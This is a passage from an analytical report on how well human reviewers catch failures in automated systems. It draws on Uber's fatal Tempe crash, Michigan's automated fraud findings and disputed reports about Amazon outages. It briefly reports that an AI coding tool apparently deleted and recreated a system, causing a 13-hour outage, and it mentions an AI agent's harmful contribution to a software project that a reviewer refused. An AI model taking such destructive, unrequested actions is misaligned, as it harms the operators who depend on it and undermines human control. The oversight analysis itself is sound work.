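| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Still moving at about 39 mph | Begins to steer |

Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It classified the woman in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber had deliberately included a one-second delay before braking to reduce false alarms and give the safety driver time to act. After the delay, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent a crash, not to make one less severe.

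The safety driver had a clear view and could have braked at any time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme, and the driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

A lack of training does not explain this. She had completed a three-week course that covered the system's limits and included practice with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, some of them away from crosswalks. She had since completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself and had received an award for her performance. The NTSB concluded that her experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

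About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned her that it was switching itself off, and she took control within three seconds. She could manage a handover when alerted, but with the woman crossing the road she had to detect the system's error herself, because the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. A company that tested only how quickly its safety drivers responded to alerts would have thought her a capable reviewer.

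The NTSB calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This is plausible, but the evidence also fits the simpler explanation that she broke a rule she knew. The programme was already streaming before she reached the public road, so her attention did not gradually fade during that drive. Complacency could have built up over the 73 earlier runs, but a deliberate breach would look the same in the records. The distinction matters to an employer because training about complacency might help someone who drifts into inattention, while someone who ignores the rules needs supervision.

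Uber had weakened its supervision. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded events and could also notice a danger or remind the driver to pay attention. Uber removed this employee so that it could run more cars, and had the driver record events instead. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed those of the driver in the crash. In under a year, Uber had caught 18 drivers using phones. It usually checked videos only after someone reported a possible breach, so the total number of drivers who used phones is unknown.

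Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Still, it shows that Uber had removed a safeguard that did not depend on anyone's attention.

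The NTSB does not assign legal fault. It named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The safety driver only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because most of the NTSB's criticism was directed at Uber.

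When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. It expanded training on distraction, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and limited its tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. These changes are sensible, but Uber made them together, so no one could tell from even a perfect safety record afterwards how much the second employee, the camera or the extra training had helped.

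### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The program decided some cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. A finding of fraud required that the agency had overpaid the person and that the person had intended to deceive it.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

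| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

News reports often give the program's error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases, so the completed review is the better source.

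Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong by the agency's later standards. This suggests that human involvement helped, but the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The program may have referred cases with stronger evidence of fraud.

The review also covered only people who had been penalized, so it left out everyone the investigators had cleared. The 44% error rate in the investigators' findings therefore cannot show whether they were good at catching errors. Suppose the program referred 1,000 accusations and 850 were wrong, the same share as among its own decisions. If investigators upheld all 150 correct accusations and 44% of their findings were wrong, they must have upheld about 118 wrong accusations and dismissed the other 732, catching 86% of the program's errors. But if only 44% of the referred accusations were wrong, the investigators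 could have approved every one and produced the same result.

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier announcement from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, helps explain what staff missed. By then, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original decision had relied on averaging a person's wages over a quarter. For example, a person might earn $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits. Averaging makes it look as though they earned $200 every week, including the weeks when they reported no work.

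The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. An investigator who used it would have reached the same result as the program, however carefully they checked the arithmetic, just as a second operator at Three Mile Island would probably have trusted the same misleading gauge. More time or more training in the agency's existing rules would not have helped. The investigators needed wage records for each week, which employers were often reluctant to supply.

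Other mistakes were easier to discover. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the person and obtained new information. In another 7.5%, new information arrived after the original decision. Some investigators might have avoided a false accusation by contacting the person or waiting longer, though others may have tried.

The agency reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so a few people may have escaped a deserved penalty because records were missing. Most people whose findings the agency reversed in the completed review had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. A program can compare payments with wage records, but judging intent usually requires asking the person what happened.

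The agency mostly attributed the errors to its methods and missing information and did not single out its investigators. Its new head of unemployment insurance said she wanted to fix problems, "not to place blame or take credit". Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a fault in importing data often led the program to accuse people based on incomplete information.

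Since August 2015, only trained staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency have decided whether someone committed fraud. A court settlement made this and related changes binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency has not published a comparable review of the staff's decisions. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they heard. This is not an error rate for trained staff, because people are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, and judges often hear new facts.

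### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* linked outages on Amazon's shopping site to changes engineers had made with AI assistance. Roytburg (2026) summarises the newspaper's account and Amazon's response in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Four serious incidents occurred within a week, one of which left shoppers unable to check out for six hours. An internal document written for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but that reference was deleted before the meeting.

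The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon already had ordinary code reviews, so the rule would have added a separate check for work done with AI.

Amazon disputes most of this. In a public statement, it says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also says that the report of new approval requirements for engineers using AI is false.

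CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. He also acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. The note and Amazon's denial could still both be accurate if the company added checks for all changes to critical systems, whether or not engineers had used AI.

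The *Financial Times* reported that existing reviews had let harmful changes through and that Amazon responded by requiring more experienced reviewers. In Amazon's account, the engineer was both the operator and the only person known to have checked the advice. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting one engineer's mistake spread too far. This is a reasonable argument about containing errors, since the same advice from a colleague could have done the same damage. But even in Amazon's account, a qualified person accepted a wrong output from an AI tool.

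Amazon has not published what the tool displayed, so it is unclear whether the engineer could reasonably have caught the mistake. A quick look might have been enough if the tool linked to the wiki page and showed when the page was last updated. If it gave only a confidently worded instruction, the engineer would have had to research the question again.

A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, but one who saw only the proposed change, and not the advice behind it, could easily have approved the change. A steady flow of requests could also cause approval fatigue, the problem that Brandwine raised three months later. Correcting or deleting old wiki pages is the maintainers' job, and it would keep the wrong advice from reaching anyone. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

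The March dispute is separate from an earlier one at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, after which Amazon did introduce mandatory peer review. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* reported that an AI coding tool called Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption there in December 2025 by deciding to delete and recreate a system. Amazon blamed an engineer's access settings.

No independent investigator has published findings on either incident. Amazon has the full records but sells AI tools, so it has a reason to play down their part in an outage. The reporters relied on internal documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon says the *Financial Times* corrected some of its first claims. The public evidence does not establish how many of the March incidents involved AI.

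### The failures that investigators see

Investigations are good at revealing mechanisms, including some that experiments tend to leave out. In most experiments on human review, the only fault is the system's wrong output. On the 737 MAX, the faulty sensor both triggered MCAS and produced conflicting alerts that made it harder for the pilots to respond. A designer who relies on a person as the backup therefore needs to check whether the same fault could disable both the system and the backup.

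However, investigators usually start with a case in which someone came to harm, so they mostly see reviewers who failed. Suppose that reviewers catch 95 out of 100 dangerous errors and each of the other five causes an accident. Investigators will study five accidents, and a reviewer will have failed in every one. They would find the same if reviewers had caught only five out of ten dangerous errors. Investigators therefore cannot tell from accident reports alone whether reviewers catch 95% of errors or half.

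Successful review often leaves little trace. The third pilot's intervention on the Lion Air aircraft became widely known only because the next flight crashed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one success that did become public, in which a human reviewer refused an AI agent's harmful contribution to a software project.

Investigators also know how the case ended, which can make a warning sign look more obvious than it was at the time. The NTSB reduced this problem in Tempe by working out when an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian, instead of assuming that the driver should have seen her as soon as the sensors detected her. Such reconstructions can show that a person had time to act, but not what share of attentive people would have acted in time.

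Companies could record successes as well as failures. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, which the system was not designed to account for. Some of those drivers may well have prevented a collision. Uber already asked drivers who took control to mark on a tablet whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. By combining those marks with a random sample of the videos, Uber could have estimated how often its drivers stepped in when they needed to, and how often they were looking at something else.
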